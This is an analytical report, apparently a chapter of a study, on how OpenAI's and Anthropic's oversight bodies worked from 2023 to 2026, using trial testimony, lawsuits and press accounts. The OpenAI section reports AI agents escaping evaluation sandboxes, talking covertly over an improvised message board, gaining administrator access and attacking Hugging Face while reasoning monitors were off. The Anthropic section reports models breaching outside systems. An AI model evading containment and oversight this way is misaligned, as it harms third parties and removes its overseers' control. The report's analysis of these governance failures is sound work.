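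Published reasons seem to help a weak body more than a strong one. The Oversight Board has few other ways to influence Meta's policies, while Novo's foundation hardly needed to persuade anyone. But the Oversight Board chose to publish from the start, and its members knew that readers would judge their arguments. The Ben & Jerry's directors went to the press after the dispute had begun, when a statement could only inflame it.

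Four cases can't separate the effects of these features, because the body with the votes also had the money and the information. But money looks like the cheapest one to fix in advance. Unilever could stop paying the foundation that the guardians supported, and in 2022 the guardians alleged that Unilever had withheld their own pay. If the SSC needed $20 million a year for independent tests and lawyers, OpenAI could put five years of funding, or $100 million, into an irrevocable trust today. That would equal about ten days of sales of the model in the Monday case, and the committee would not have to ask for the money during a dispute.

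## OpenAI from 2023 to 2026

In 2023 the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit had more power over the company than the OpenAI Foundation has today. They controlled the for-profit business outright, and investors could not vote them out. On 17 November, four of the six directors dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. Five days later he had his job back, and three of the four were leaving the board.

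### Why the directors acted

In its announcement, the board gave one reason, that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the directors, and no examples. Much of the detail came out in spring 2026 at the trial of *Musk v. Altman*, in which Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, accused Altman and others of abandoning its charitable purpose.

Helen Toner, an AI safety researcher and one of the four, testified that the dismissal began when Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a fellow director, came to her with serious concerns. He had been thinking about the problem for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Toner blamed a pattern of behavior involving "honesty and candor" rather than any one act (Robertson and Lopatto, The Verge, 2026). Courthouse News' *AI safety gets spotlight in Musk OpenAI feud* reported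 that Tasha McCauley, another of the four, testified that "smaller interactions" had made her doubt whether she could trust Altman.

The directors also knew little about their own company. Toner found out about ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter. She testified that this hadn't surprised her, because she was used to the board being poorly informed. The consumer group Public Citizen had already cited the episode in 2024, in *California’s Attorney General Must Investigate OpenAI’s Non-Profit Status and Valuation*, as a sign that the business controlled the nonprofit rather than the reverse.

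Mira Murati, the chief technology officer in 2023, gave the testimony most directly about a safety decision. She said that Altman had not been truthful about whether a new model needed review by the deployment safety board, the internal group that evaluated risky releases (Particle.news, *Mira Murati Testifies Sam Altman Misled Her on Safety Review*). She also testified that he would say one thing to one person and the opposite to another (The Standard, *In OpenAI trial former technology chief says Altman sowed chaos*). She and Sutskever supplied the documents behind the dismissal, according to *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*. Adams and Ferreira's model predicts that a chief executive will tell a strict board little, and OpenAI's board got its evidence from two senior executives who bypassed Altman.

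Safety was part of the background, but no witness described a choice between a dangerous release and a sum of money. The board that took over hired a law firm to review the dismissal. In March 2024 OpenAI announced the firm's conclusions that a breakdown in trust, not concern about product safety, had caused the dismissal, and that Altman's conduct had not required it. The company published only a summary. The episode therefore shows more about whether a board can remove a chief executive it distrusts than about how it would handle the Monday release. The two are connected, because a board can do little about a model if it can't trust what it hears about it.

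### Five days

Nearly all the employees signed a letter threatening to resign and join Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor and its supplier of computing power. The letter had nearly 670 signatures by Fan and Nguyen's count, and more than 750 according to the trial evidence. Microsoft had offered the employees jobs, which removed most of the risk of carrying out the threat. The staff and Microsoft could put pressure on the directors without having a vote on the nonprofit's board, which is why the chapter on amoral drift treats the episode as its main example of "superstakeholders".

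The two insiders who had supplied the evidence also ended up siding with Altman. Sutskever signed the employees' letter. Murati, who was briefly interim chief executive, backed Altman's return because she believed the company was at catastrophic risk of falling apart, according to Particle.news. She hadn't changed her mind about his honesty, but she thought a damaged company with him was better than no company, and the directors could not prove otherwise within a weekend.

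The directors had made their position worse by explaining so little. Employees had to choose between a chief executive they knew and directors most of them had never met, who would not say what he had done. Toner said in a 2024 podcast that the directors had kept their plan secret because they expected Altman to do everything he could to stop it. She may well have been right, but the secrecy left them without allies when they needed them. Directors in Chemmanur and Fedaseyeu's model have the same difficulty when they can't safely talk before a vote.

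The board's power to remove the chief executive worked as written, but employees and suppliers with no formal power over the decision got it reversed. OpenAI's present structure partly addresses this, since the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can stop a model's release without dismissing anyone. But if the Foundation used its strongest power, replacing the company's directors, it would face resistance from the same employees and suppliers.

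### What the jury decided

On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, a nine-member jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late (Michigan Public, 2026). He had filed in 2024, beyond the three-year limit. The jury's role was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed and dismissed the case.

Because Elon Musk brought his claims too late, the jurors did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its nonprofit origins, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). He had alleged breach of a charitable trust and unjust enrichment, meaning that the founders had profited unfairly from the breach. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reports that the jurors also did not decide whether Microsoft had helped with any breach. They did not consider OpenAI's defense that Musk's own behavior, including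 attempts to hire its staff for a rival, should bar his claims either. OpenAI had argued throughout that he sued mainly to hurt a competitor.

The verdict therefore does not show whether OpenAI kept its promises. It did remove one possible enforcer, since a wealthy and strongly motivated private plaintiff could not get a ruling on the substance. The attorneys general of California and Delaware are now the people best placed to seek one. The testimony has been more useful than the verdict, because several people had to answer questions under oath about matters that OpenAI has no duty to publish.

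### The price of criticizing a former employer

Murati, Toner and Sutskever testified because a court required it. Until May 2024, many former OpenAI employees had a financial reason to say nothing. OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticize the company, and its documents allowed it to cancel the vested equity of anyone who refused. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed, so few outsiders knew about it until the news site Vox published an investigation. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left that spring, refused to sign even though he expected to lose equity that made up most of his family's wealth.

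Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the provision should never have been there, and that he had not known about it. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to cancel equity. Within days OpenAI dropped the provision and told former employees that it would not hold them to their promise of silence.

None of the formal mechanisms in this case had any effect that outsiders could see. One employee was willing to lose the money, and a journalist wrote about it. An engineer with $4 million in vested shares would have had to risk all of it to give one critical interview, far more than the $200,000 that the reviewer in the Monday case would lose from a delay. The threat worked whether or not OpenAI ever carried it out, because people who kept quiet never tested it. OpenAI has not published how many people signed, and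 nobody can say what they would otherwise have disclosed.

The open letter on a right to warn followed in June. Its thirteen signatories, most of them from OpenAI and several of them anonymous, asked AI companies for four commitments:

- to make no agreements that prevent criticism over risks;
- to provide an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organization;
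- to support a culture of open criticism;
- not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

OpenAI replied that it agreed rigorous debate was needed and already had an anonymous hotline. California's SB 53 later met part of the second request by requiring large developers to pass anonymous warnings to their directors. The law did not require them to pass warnings to an independent organization, an omission that became important in 2026.

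### Two formal delays

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) has existed in its present form, with Zico Kolter as chair, since September 2024. Outsiders had little reason to believe that it had ever used its main power, which is to delay model releases, until Kolter testified in *Musk v. Altman* on 12 May 2026. He said that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay" of a model, and that on many other occasions its questions or requests for more data before final review had ended up delaying a release. He also said that nobody had pushed back when the committee used its authority.

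Not For Private Gain (2026), a group of legal advocates who had opposed OpenAI's original restructuring plan, quotes this testimony in a review of the company's compliance and counts it as evidence that OpenAI has kept one of its commitments. The testimony is the best direct evidence that a mission guardian at an AI developer has delayed a product, and the person who made the requests gave it under oath.

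The delays' effect on OpenAI's business is hard to judge. Kolter's testimony, as the advocates quote it, doesn't identify the models or give the dates, reasons or lengths of the delays. A two-day delay while engineers rerun a test would do almost no harm, but the SSC is meant to be able to impose a two-month delay even while a rival launches. Executives may not have resisted because they accept the committee's authority even when its decisions hurt the business, or because it has never made such a decision. The delays could also have come before the October 2025 restructuring agreements, when the committee served a nonprofit with broader control.

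The informal delays may matter more than the formal ones. A committee that asks for more data before approving a release doesn't have to accuse anyone of wrongdoing, and the company can supply the data or wait. The Israeli boards that Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach studied also tended to ask for more information rather than refuse.

According to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), the agreements with the attorneys general count everything the SSC's members do or decide as a safety and security issue. This strengthens the committee, because once it takes up a question, the company's directors may consider only the mission, and an executive can't avoid that stricter duty by calling the question a matter of launch timing. It is still unclear what else counts as a safety and security issue. Part of the committee's authority rests on a September 2024 document that OpenAI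 has not published.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The committee's hardest test came in the summer of 2026 and did not involve a release. OpenAI was training and evaluating models on cybersecurity tasks inside sandboxes, closed environments that are supposed to have no outside connection, and the agents found a way out. The table follows the advocates' reconstruction, which draws on OpenAI's technical report and press accounts.

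| 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | Agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart begin using an improvised message board. A team notices that month but does not understand its significance |
| 27 June | Staff responding to suspicious activity trace it to an evaluation and advise that stopping it "was not required" |
| 4 July | Agents crash an internal server. OpenAI rebuilds it, which also happens to erase the message board |
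| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the cybersecurity evaluations. The agents soon find another way to communicate |
| Mid-July | About 700 agents attack the AI platform Hugging Face for roughly two and a half days |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack, having reported it to the police |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |

Around 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Those that attacked Hugging Face took over 17,000 actions, ran code on its production servers, stole internal credentials and copied private code. Other agents gained administrator access to OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI has acknowledged that its software that monitors models' written reasoning for signs of trouble was not running on these evaluations. The company took about a week to realize that its models were behind the attack.

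OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". It promised stronger controls on agents, more isolated test environments and more spending on ways to intervene quickly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Its spokesperson has since said that every major AI laboratory has identified the same problem. That is partly true, as models from Anthropic and Meta also got into other organizations' systems during tests. The advocates reply that a contractor's configuration errors caused those cases, whereas OpenAI's agents discovered unknown flaws in its defenses and worked together. OpenAI was also the only one of these companies that noticed its incident early and failed to fix it.

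### What the committee knew

The advice on 27 June not to stop the evaluation and the decision to resume on 7 July each saved time. Under the restructuring agreements, anyone making these decisions on behalf of the company's board would have had to ignore that saving. But there is no sign that either decision reached a board. Employees seem to have treated these decisions as engineering problems, and the charter's rule about directors' duties doesn't bind them.

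Nothing public shows whether the SSC heard about the message board in May, the alert in June or the crash in July, but OpenAI afterwards gave the committee oversight of the company's investigation. The agreements gave the SSC authority over model development as well as deployment, so it could have demanded that the tests stop. A release is easier to oversee because it has a date, a launch plan and a final review, and Kolter's account of the delays concerns that final review. A training run that has been going since May has no obvious point at which somebody must ask the committee.

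The committee may also have had no staff to look for problems on its behalf. Its members are part-time directors, and the advocates found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to help them oversee the company. The Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026, nearly five months after the restructuring, mostly to give away money. In September it still had no chief executive. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in May that research and safety were the company's job and described the nonprofit as a grantmaking organization. The company does run the safety tests, but his description is worrying because it implies that the company also checks them.

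A company can hold back for safety without an order from its guardian, as OpenAI did in August. After concluding that its next major model, Astra, might have critical cyber capabilities, it paused a significant share of the work on Astra until that work could move to more secure systems. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August and has since released Astra. This is the clearest public case of OpenAI giving up speed for safety. The advocates credit the company's Preparedness Framework, its policy on when a model is safe enough to develop or release, but don't say whether the committee played any part.

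They are more critical of the Preparedness Framework itself. OpenAI committed to reviewing it at least once a year, but as of September had not updated it since April 2025, and it described no safeguards for a model as dangerous as Astra might be. In May 2026 OpenAI also published a narrower document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with SB 53 and European rules. The Preparedness Framework applies to models used internally and calls for halting development when some dangers reach critical levels, while the newer document covers mostly models deployed to outsiders. SB 53 penalizes a company for breaking its own framework, so if the law applies only to the newer document, OpenAI can be fined only for breaking the weaker of its two policies.

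### Directors on both sides

When the advocates wrote their review, nine of the Foundation's ten directors, all except Kolter, also sat on the company's board. If the Foundation had wanted to dismiss directors over the break-in, nearly everyone voting would have been judging themselves or their closest colleagues.

The agreements gave OpenAI until late October to appoint a second director who served only on the Foundation's board. On 9 September it appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped to develop the technique of training models on human feedback. An advocacy coalition's *OpenAI Report Card* calls this the bare minimum and the timing a public relations move, since it came in the middle of an uproar over safety. That is a little ungenerous, because OpenAI met the deadline about six weeks early and chose someone likely to ask hard questions. But Christiano and Kolter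 are only two of the Foundation's eleven directors, so to reach a majority they would need the votes of four colleagues who also sit on the company's board.

Many of those colleagues do business with OpenAI. By the advocates' count, six of the ten directors before Christiano's appointment had commercial ties to the company or its market:

- Altman holds investments in OpenAI's suppliers and partners.
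- Taylor runs Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models.
- Adam D'Angelo runs Quora, a major customer.
- Adebayo Ogunlesi's investment firm is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centers.
- David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July, run two banks, Nubank and BNY, that are customers.

Altman is the only director who is an employee, so the company has its majority of independent directors if independence is defined narrowly. The agreements let the company's own board judge whether any other tie could compromise a director. According to LAist, OpenAI did not answer when the news site CalMatters asked in 2025 how it would protect the Foundation's independence. It has not confirmed who sits on the three committees that only independent directors may join.

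Some of these ties give directors a reason to be cautious. A bank that relies on OpenAI's models would be badly hurt if one of the models attacked it. But customers want new products on time, and a fellow director who is also a client has a reason to stay on good terms with the chief executive.

The certificate of incorporation allows other shareholders to remove a director by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the directors can be removed in any twelve months. California's memorandum had left open whether they could. If votes are proportional to ownership and the Foundation voted its original 26 percent against a removal, its opponents would need about 90 percent of the remaining votes. Investors are therefore unlikely to use this power over an ordinary disagreement. Removal becomes more realistic if the company issues a lot of new stock to outsiders, because that shrinks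 the Foundation's share.

The Foundation has a financial stake too, worth around $200 billion in 2026. A delay that lowered the share price by 5 percent would cost it about $10 billion that it could otherwise give away. It also holds a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within fifteen years. The advocates worry that these incentives favor speed.

### Twenty commitments after a year

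In October 2025 Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, announced that his office had won concessions to make sure that "safety will be prioritized" (California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) has the full statement). The advocates' review goes through twenty commitments one by one. They judged OpenAI compliant on five, including keeping the Foundation's special shares and its headquarters in California. On eight more they could only presume that it was complying, because nothing public showed otherwise. Three they called potentially noncompliant:

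- that directors consider only the mission on safety questions;
- that the company give the Foundation the staff and resources it needs;
- that most of the company's directors be independent.

The other four were incomplete, uncertain or not yet due.

The authors are advocates who consider the restructuring a loss for the public, and they interpret doubtful cases against OpenAI. The break-in, for instance, shows bad decisions but not what any director considered when making them. Their list of what they could not find out is more persuasive than their grades. The contract that gives the SSC its approval right and the agreement on staff and resources are both private. Outsiders don't know what the company's managers tell the attorneys general at their regular meetings, or how often they meet.

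OpenAI's annual public report on its progress towards its mission could fill some of these gaps. The company had not published the first one when the advocates finished their review in September 2026, and they expected it around the anniversary of the restructuring in late October. They asked OpenAI to explain in the report when the SSC had delayed models, what the committee had heard about the incidents before the break-in, and whether its rights would survive a stock market listing. But a report that covered only grants and scientific progress would probably satisfy the memorandum.

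According to the Economic Security Project, a coalition of other advocates had already asked Attorney General Bonta in May to examine whether the Foundation's structure gave the company independent oversight, and to do so before OpenAI sold shares to the public. The coalition was concerned about conflicts of interest, and the break-in two months later made that concern look less abstract.

### Three researchers lose their jobs

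Safety staff are the people most likely to know about such incidents early. OpenAI's head of safety systems announced that he was leaving a few days before the attack on Hugging Face, though no public evidence connects the two. That autumn the company dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, whom it accused of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organization. The Wall Street Journal first reported the dismissals, and Common Dreams, a progressive news site, collected the reactions.

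An OpenAI spokesperson said an investigation had confirmed that the three "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" and broke the company's trust. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, said OpenAI seemed to be "firing whistleblowers" and asked what it was hiding. Shaunna Thomas, who runs a political group that campaigns on AI, accused the company of punishing the people it had hired to keep the public safe.

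Neither side has published evidence that would settle the dispute. OpenAI has not identified the information or the organization. The information could have been a list of security flaws useful to an attacker, or test results that outside evaluators need. A rule about confidential material is reasonable in itself, because a company needs some secrecy to protect its models from theft.

Both descriptions could be accurate, since an employee can break a real policy over a real safety concern. The law offers little help in that case. SB 53 doesn't cover reports to outside safety organizations, so if the three did what OpenAI says, it probably wouldn't protect them even if everything they shared was alarming. The employees who signed the 2024 letter had asked for this kind of channel, an independent organization that staff could approach with concerns.

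The dismissed researchers then wrote to the SSC, which is well placed to examine whether a dismissal has frightened other safety staff because it sits outside the company's management. Its authority over "safety and security processes and practices" arguably covers how those staff may raise concerns. But it has no explicit power over hiring and firing, and OpenAI announced that the company would investigate the case internally. The public knows the result of that investigation but not the reasoning behind it.

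### California goes to court

On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI and the OpenAI Foundation. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he alleges that OpenAI knowingly trained and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards, ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped, and misled the public about how closely it supervised them. He blames a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety.

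The suit claims that OpenAI violated California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and that its testing is a public nuisance, meaning something that harms a community or a large number of people. The state could bring either claim against a company that had never been a nonprofit. Neither is a claim for breach of the restructuring agreements, and the introduction to the complaint does not mention them. The unfair competition claim is broad enough for the state to use a broken commitment as evidence, but the case as the attorney general framed it doesn't depend on one.

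Bonta also had a contract to enforce under the agreements, and his authority over charities let him question the Foundation's directors about their duties. But proving that a director considered profit on a safety question would require evidence of what she was thinking, or at least of what was said in her meetings. It is easier to prove that a company told the public its sandboxes were secure and that 700 agents then got out of them. Suing over misleading statements also gives OpenAI's voluntary policies some force that SB 53 doesn't. The complaint accuses OpenAI of failing to follow its own internal policies while assuring the public that its safeguards were sound, so a promise in the Preparedness Framework can cost the company money if a court decides that it was misleading.

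The penalties would be small. The state asks for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 episodes as one violation each by both defendants, the total would be $400,000, less than an hour's sales of the model in the Monday case. If it counted each of the 17,000 actions against Hugging Face that way, the total would be $85 million. The larger threats are the two orders Bonta wants, which would make OpenAI change how it tests its models and give up profits from the practices in question, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

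OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, answered that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major laboratory has found. He told CBS News (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*) that the company had made an extensive and transparent effort to understand what happened. OpenAI has published a good deal, including a long technical report, an outside investigation by METR and Redwood Research, and its framework for disclosing misaligned behavior. No court has yet ruled on any of the allegations.

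Bonta disputes that OpenAI has been transparent. He served the company with a subpoena in the autumn and alleges that it answered with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reported his claim that the company withheld details about "the full universe of incidents". This is the most discouraging evidence about the restructuring agreements, which entitle his office to meet the company's senior managers every quarter to get timely information. If his account is right, he still needed a subpoena after a year of these meetings, and then had to sue because the subpoena was not enough.

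He still filed it, which was not an easy decision for a California official. The state attracted $366 billion in AI venture capital in 2026, about half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and budget projections show that money turning the state's deficit into a surplus, the Los Angeles Times reported. An outside enforcer therefore acted despite its own government's financial interest in the company, but it did so four months after the harm, over conduct that had begun in May. Other authorities are following. A group of attorneys general that includes Pennsylvania's has demanded answers from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, and the Federal Trade Commission demanded documents from both OpenAI and Anthropic in October.

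The complaint's introduction treats the Foundation and the company as a single "OpenAI" and doesn't describe what either board did. Bonta could ask for the SSC's minutes as the case proceeds, and those would show whether anyone told the committee about the message board before July. Kolter described the two delays only because a lawyer in a different lawsuit asked him.

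## Anthropic's Trust from 2023 to 2026

No trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is known to have answered questions under oath, as Kolter did. Most of what outsiders know about the Trust comes from Anthropic's announcements, which describe in detail who joined and left but include very little about what the trustees did.

### Seventeen months to a majority

Anthropic wrote an earlier version of the Trust into its investment documents in 2021 and spent the next two years revising it, according to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*. Time reported in 2024 that the Trust's seats on the five-member board would rise from one to two that July and to three that November, because Anthropic had already raised enough money to trigger both increases.

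| Date | Directors | Trustees |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | The Trust may elect one of five | Neil Buddy Shah (chair), Kanika Bahl, Paul Christiano, Jason Matheny and Zach Robinson |
| By April 2024 | | Christiano leaves before taking a post at the US government's AI Safety Institute |
| May 2024 | The Trust elects its first director, Jay Kreps of the data company Confluent | |
| November 2024 | The Trust may elect three of five | |
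| January 2026 | | Bahl and Robinson leave; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar joins |
| April 2026 | Vas Narasimhan's appointment gives the Trust's choices a majority | |
| May 2026 | Kreps resigns | |
| August 2026 | | Cuéllar leaves for a job at Anthropic |

The Trust could have appointed a majority of the board from November 2024, but its appointees did not make up a majority until 14 April 2026 (Buntz 2026, *Anthropic’s oversight trust just hit majority control*), still within the four years that Anthropic had allowed itself. The trustees may simply have searched carefully, since their choices included Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix and now Anthropic's lead independent director.

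The Trust's majority lasted less than seven weeks, because Kreps resigned in May, and his seat was still empty in early October. Some press reports say that filling the seventh seat requires a committee's consent, which may explain the vacancy. Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, a partly machine-written summary of a news story, reports that the founders are expected to control this committee. If the requirement applies to Kreps's old seat, the Trust can't restore its majority without the founders' agreement.

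### Who the trustees have been

Shah is the only founding trustee who remains. Christiano now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. When Bahl and Robinson left, Anthropic (2026) published farewell statements in which both praised how seriously its leaders took safety. Companies rarely publish critical farewells, but neither trustee held shares that might have given them a reason to be polite.

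Cuéllar's departure raises a harder question because he went to work for the company he had been overseeing. A former justice of California's Supreme Court, he joined the Trust in January 2026 and left that August to become Anthropic's first Chief Global Affairs Officer, according to Social Science Space (2026).

According to Anthropic, trustees own no equity, don't share in the profits and are paid only for their time. This is meant to give them nothing to gain from a launch. But a trustee who might like a senior job at the company, which could come with stock, has a reason to stay on good terms with its managers. Nothing suggests that Cuéllar held back for this reason. Barring trustees from working for Anthropic for two years after they leave would remove the doubt. The New York Stock Exchange has a similar rule, under which a director who worked for the company in the past three years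 doesn't count as independent.

The trustees' expertise has changed too. They are meant to cover AI safety, among other fields, and in 2023 Christiano did. When Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, joined in 2026, the other trustees were Shah, Cuéllar and Richard Fontaine. Anthropic described the four men's combined experience as covering global health, national security, law, policy and economics, and did not mention AI safety. If the reviewer's finding in the hypothetical Monday release reached them, they would probably need someone else to explain it, and the people who know the model best work for Anthropic.

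### What the trustees are told

Anthropic says the trustees advise its board and leaders on critical decisions, especially those involving the risks of AI. It hasn't announced how often they meet, or whether the trustees or the managers determine which decisions are critical. Nor has it announced any case in which it gave the Trust the required notice of a major action, or in which the trustees replied.

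In the founding statement, Anthropic wrote that it did not expect trustees to intervene in daily decisions or "our ordinary commercial strategy". It expected them to be concerned mainly with extreme events and long-range questions, such as making sure that leaders have reasons to test future models for catastrophic risks before trying to be first to market.

The Monday release does not clearly fit either. The sales team sees it as a launch date, and a model that helps novices attack hospitals might not count as an extreme event until somebody uses it for an attack. Managers could sincerely believe they had nothing to tell the trustees. At OpenAI, by contrast, the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) reviews major releases whether or not managers find them worrying.

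### The Mythos rollout

The only reported case of the Trust influencing a release concerns Mythos, a model that Anthropic at first offered only to a limited group of users. The claim comes from the Financial Times, which relied on an unnamed source. Other outlets that repeat it add no evidence unless they have their own source.

People close to a board often can't speak openly, so an unnamed source can still be right. But the story leaves out the most important fact, which is what the managers would have done without the trustees. The trustees may have talked them out of a general launch, or only approved a limited rollout the managers had already chosen. Only the first would show that the Trust can change the company's decisions, but a source could honestly describe either as influence.

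It is also unclear how much a limited rollout costs the company. The company loses some sales, but the first customers may be large organizations that pay well, and it can widen access later. Kolter's testimony about OpenAI is stronger evidence than the Mythos story, which has no named witness, even though Kolter named no models.

### Decisions that could cost money

Anthropic faced several costly conflicts in 2026, and the public record gives the Trust no part in any of them.

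Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets rules for matching safeguards to the danger of its models. In February the company dropped the policy's commitment to pause if its safeguards fell behind (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). A promise to pause is among the most demanding an AI developer can make, so a body that guards a company's mission has good reason to scrutinize any proposal to remove it. Earlier versions of the policy had the board consult the Trust before approving changes, so the trustees probably knew about this one. They may have objected and been overruled, since their appointees were still a minority on the board. They may also have agreed, because a company that pauses alone can hand the lead to a less careful rival.

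The dispute with the Pentagon began at about the same time. Officials wanted Anthropic to loosen its limits on military use of its models, and threatened it with a hostile regulatory designation and with the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to fill its orders. If Anthropic refused, it could lose government contracts and frighten other customers. The Trust was built to protect the company's mission from investors, and its power over board seats does not protect the company from a federal statute. The trustees could still have encouraged the managers to hold firm or urged them to compromise, but there is no public evidence that they did either.

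The third case was most like the Monday release because models broke into real computers. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that Claude models had got into outside organizations' systems during security tests that were mistakenly connected to the internet. *Anthropic Researcher Quits* (Gonzales, 2026) reports that Anthropic later found another case, from January, while gathering records for the outside evaluator METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. In the case that worried Anthropic most, the model Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public library, and 15 outside systems installed it.

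In September, Anthropic also withdrew part of its first explanation, admitting that it had been too strong to say the models seemed to think the systems were part of the exercise. To its credit, it made this correction publicly two months before selling shares, when doing so could have hurt the company. But it had taken about seven months to notice the January case, and nobody has reported whether the trustees asked why. OpenAI at least announced that the SSC would oversee its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in.

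### The listing

Anthropic's decision to sell shares to the public was a test of the Trust, because a listing brings in a great deal of money and many new owners who want to make more. The sale raised $81 billion and left the company with about $230 billion in cash, according to The Irish Times. The $600 million delay in the Monday case would use up about a quarter of one percent of that. Anthropic has also indicated that it probably won't need to sell more shares for the foreseeable future, so it can disappoint investors for a while without running short of money.

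Anthropic's spending plans create pressure in the opposite direction. It has outlined $900 billion of spending on computing infrastructure by 2045, several times the cash it holds, and most of the rest has to come from sales or borrowing. Staff can now check the share price every day, so they will also see what a delay costs.

Critics object that the trust agreement is largely unpublished, that the founders gained a majority of general votes at the listing, and that a large enough majority can use the fail-safe to override the trustees. Gadinis, the Berkeley law professor, told reporters that the Trust can hold Anthropic to account on safety only to a limited extent, according to Head Topics. Sarah Kreps of Cornell worries about an echo chamber in Silicon Valley, where leaders are so sure their work benefits humanity that they may not ask how to measure the benefit. That criticism could also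 apply to the trustees, because Anthropic chose the first ones and has a say in who succeeds them.

Anthropic replies that it designed the arrangement to be stable but still correctable. In its founding statement, it called the Trust an experiment and said that it is rare to get something like this right on the first try. That was a fair reason for a fail-safe in 2023, but it is less persuasive after the listing, when the stakes are higher and the company has published nothing that would let outsiders judge the experiment. Anthropic wrote that "we are empiricists and want to see how it works", but it didn't say what result would count as failure.

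Anthropic also points to its prospectus, which warned investors that serving the mission could lead the company to delay or abandon opportunities, as NDTV Profit reported, and that its decisions could lower the value of the shares. A shareholder who sues over a delayed model will find it hard to claim surprise after that warning, so directors have one less reason to fear delaying. But Anthropic gave up little by including the warning, which doesn't seem to have put buyers off, since the share price rose on the first day. Investors may have accepted the risk of costly delays, or they may not have expected any.

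### Objections from outside

On 7 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI before Anthropic, announced on social media that he was resigning. He accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives" and wrote that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). He said people at Anthropic understand the danger but are locked in a race to get there first.

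Coxon gave up money to say so. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he left after four months and that his first Anthropic shares would have vested two months later, at roughly the time the company listed. He pointed out that he no longer gained from a high valuation. He still owns shares in OpenAI, a rival that might benefit from damage to Anthropic, though he criticized OpenAI at least as harshly.

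His allegations were milder than the headlines. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep ahead of competitors, and he told WIRED that it was "far and away the most responsible player" of the two. He feared that a company under pressure to race would eventually cut corners or "skip steps in the oversight process". Anthropic answered that it had always acknowledged the benefits and dangers of AI, and that legally enforceable rules could help competing developers coordinate.

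None of these reports mentions Coxon taking his concerns to his managers, the board or the trustees first. He may have done so privately. He might also not have bothered, because internal channels suit an employee who has seen a broken rule or a specific hazard, and he was complaining about the whole industry's race. A compliance officer couldn't have investigated that. The trustees could have discussed it, since Anthropic set them up to consider long-range questions like this, but no public account describes a way for an employee to approach them.

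Two people who stayed also spoke out. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was correct, put the chance that AI will kill everyone within a decade at over 10 percent, and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI developers, including senior researchers at Anthropic, had signed a letter calling for tools to slow automated AI development.

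Hubinger and Marks's criticism is better evidence about dissent at Anthropic than the resignation is. They criticized their employer's prospects under their own names, weeks before a listing that would make many of their colleagues rich, which suggests that they didn't expect to be dismissed for it. Staff leaving OpenAI in 2024 had risked losing their vested shares for saying much less. But open discussion doesn't give anyone the power to stop a model, and Marks's remark suggests that Anthropic keeps going even though its most senior people are worried.

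The protesters outside Nasdaq's building in New York on 19 November had even less influence. Inside, Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would not "bend to either business or political pressure" and would take "as long as is necessary to have confidence" in the safety of its systems. The trustees are supposed to look after the interests of people like the protesters, who cannot vote for the trustees or formally petition them.

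### A record without a fight

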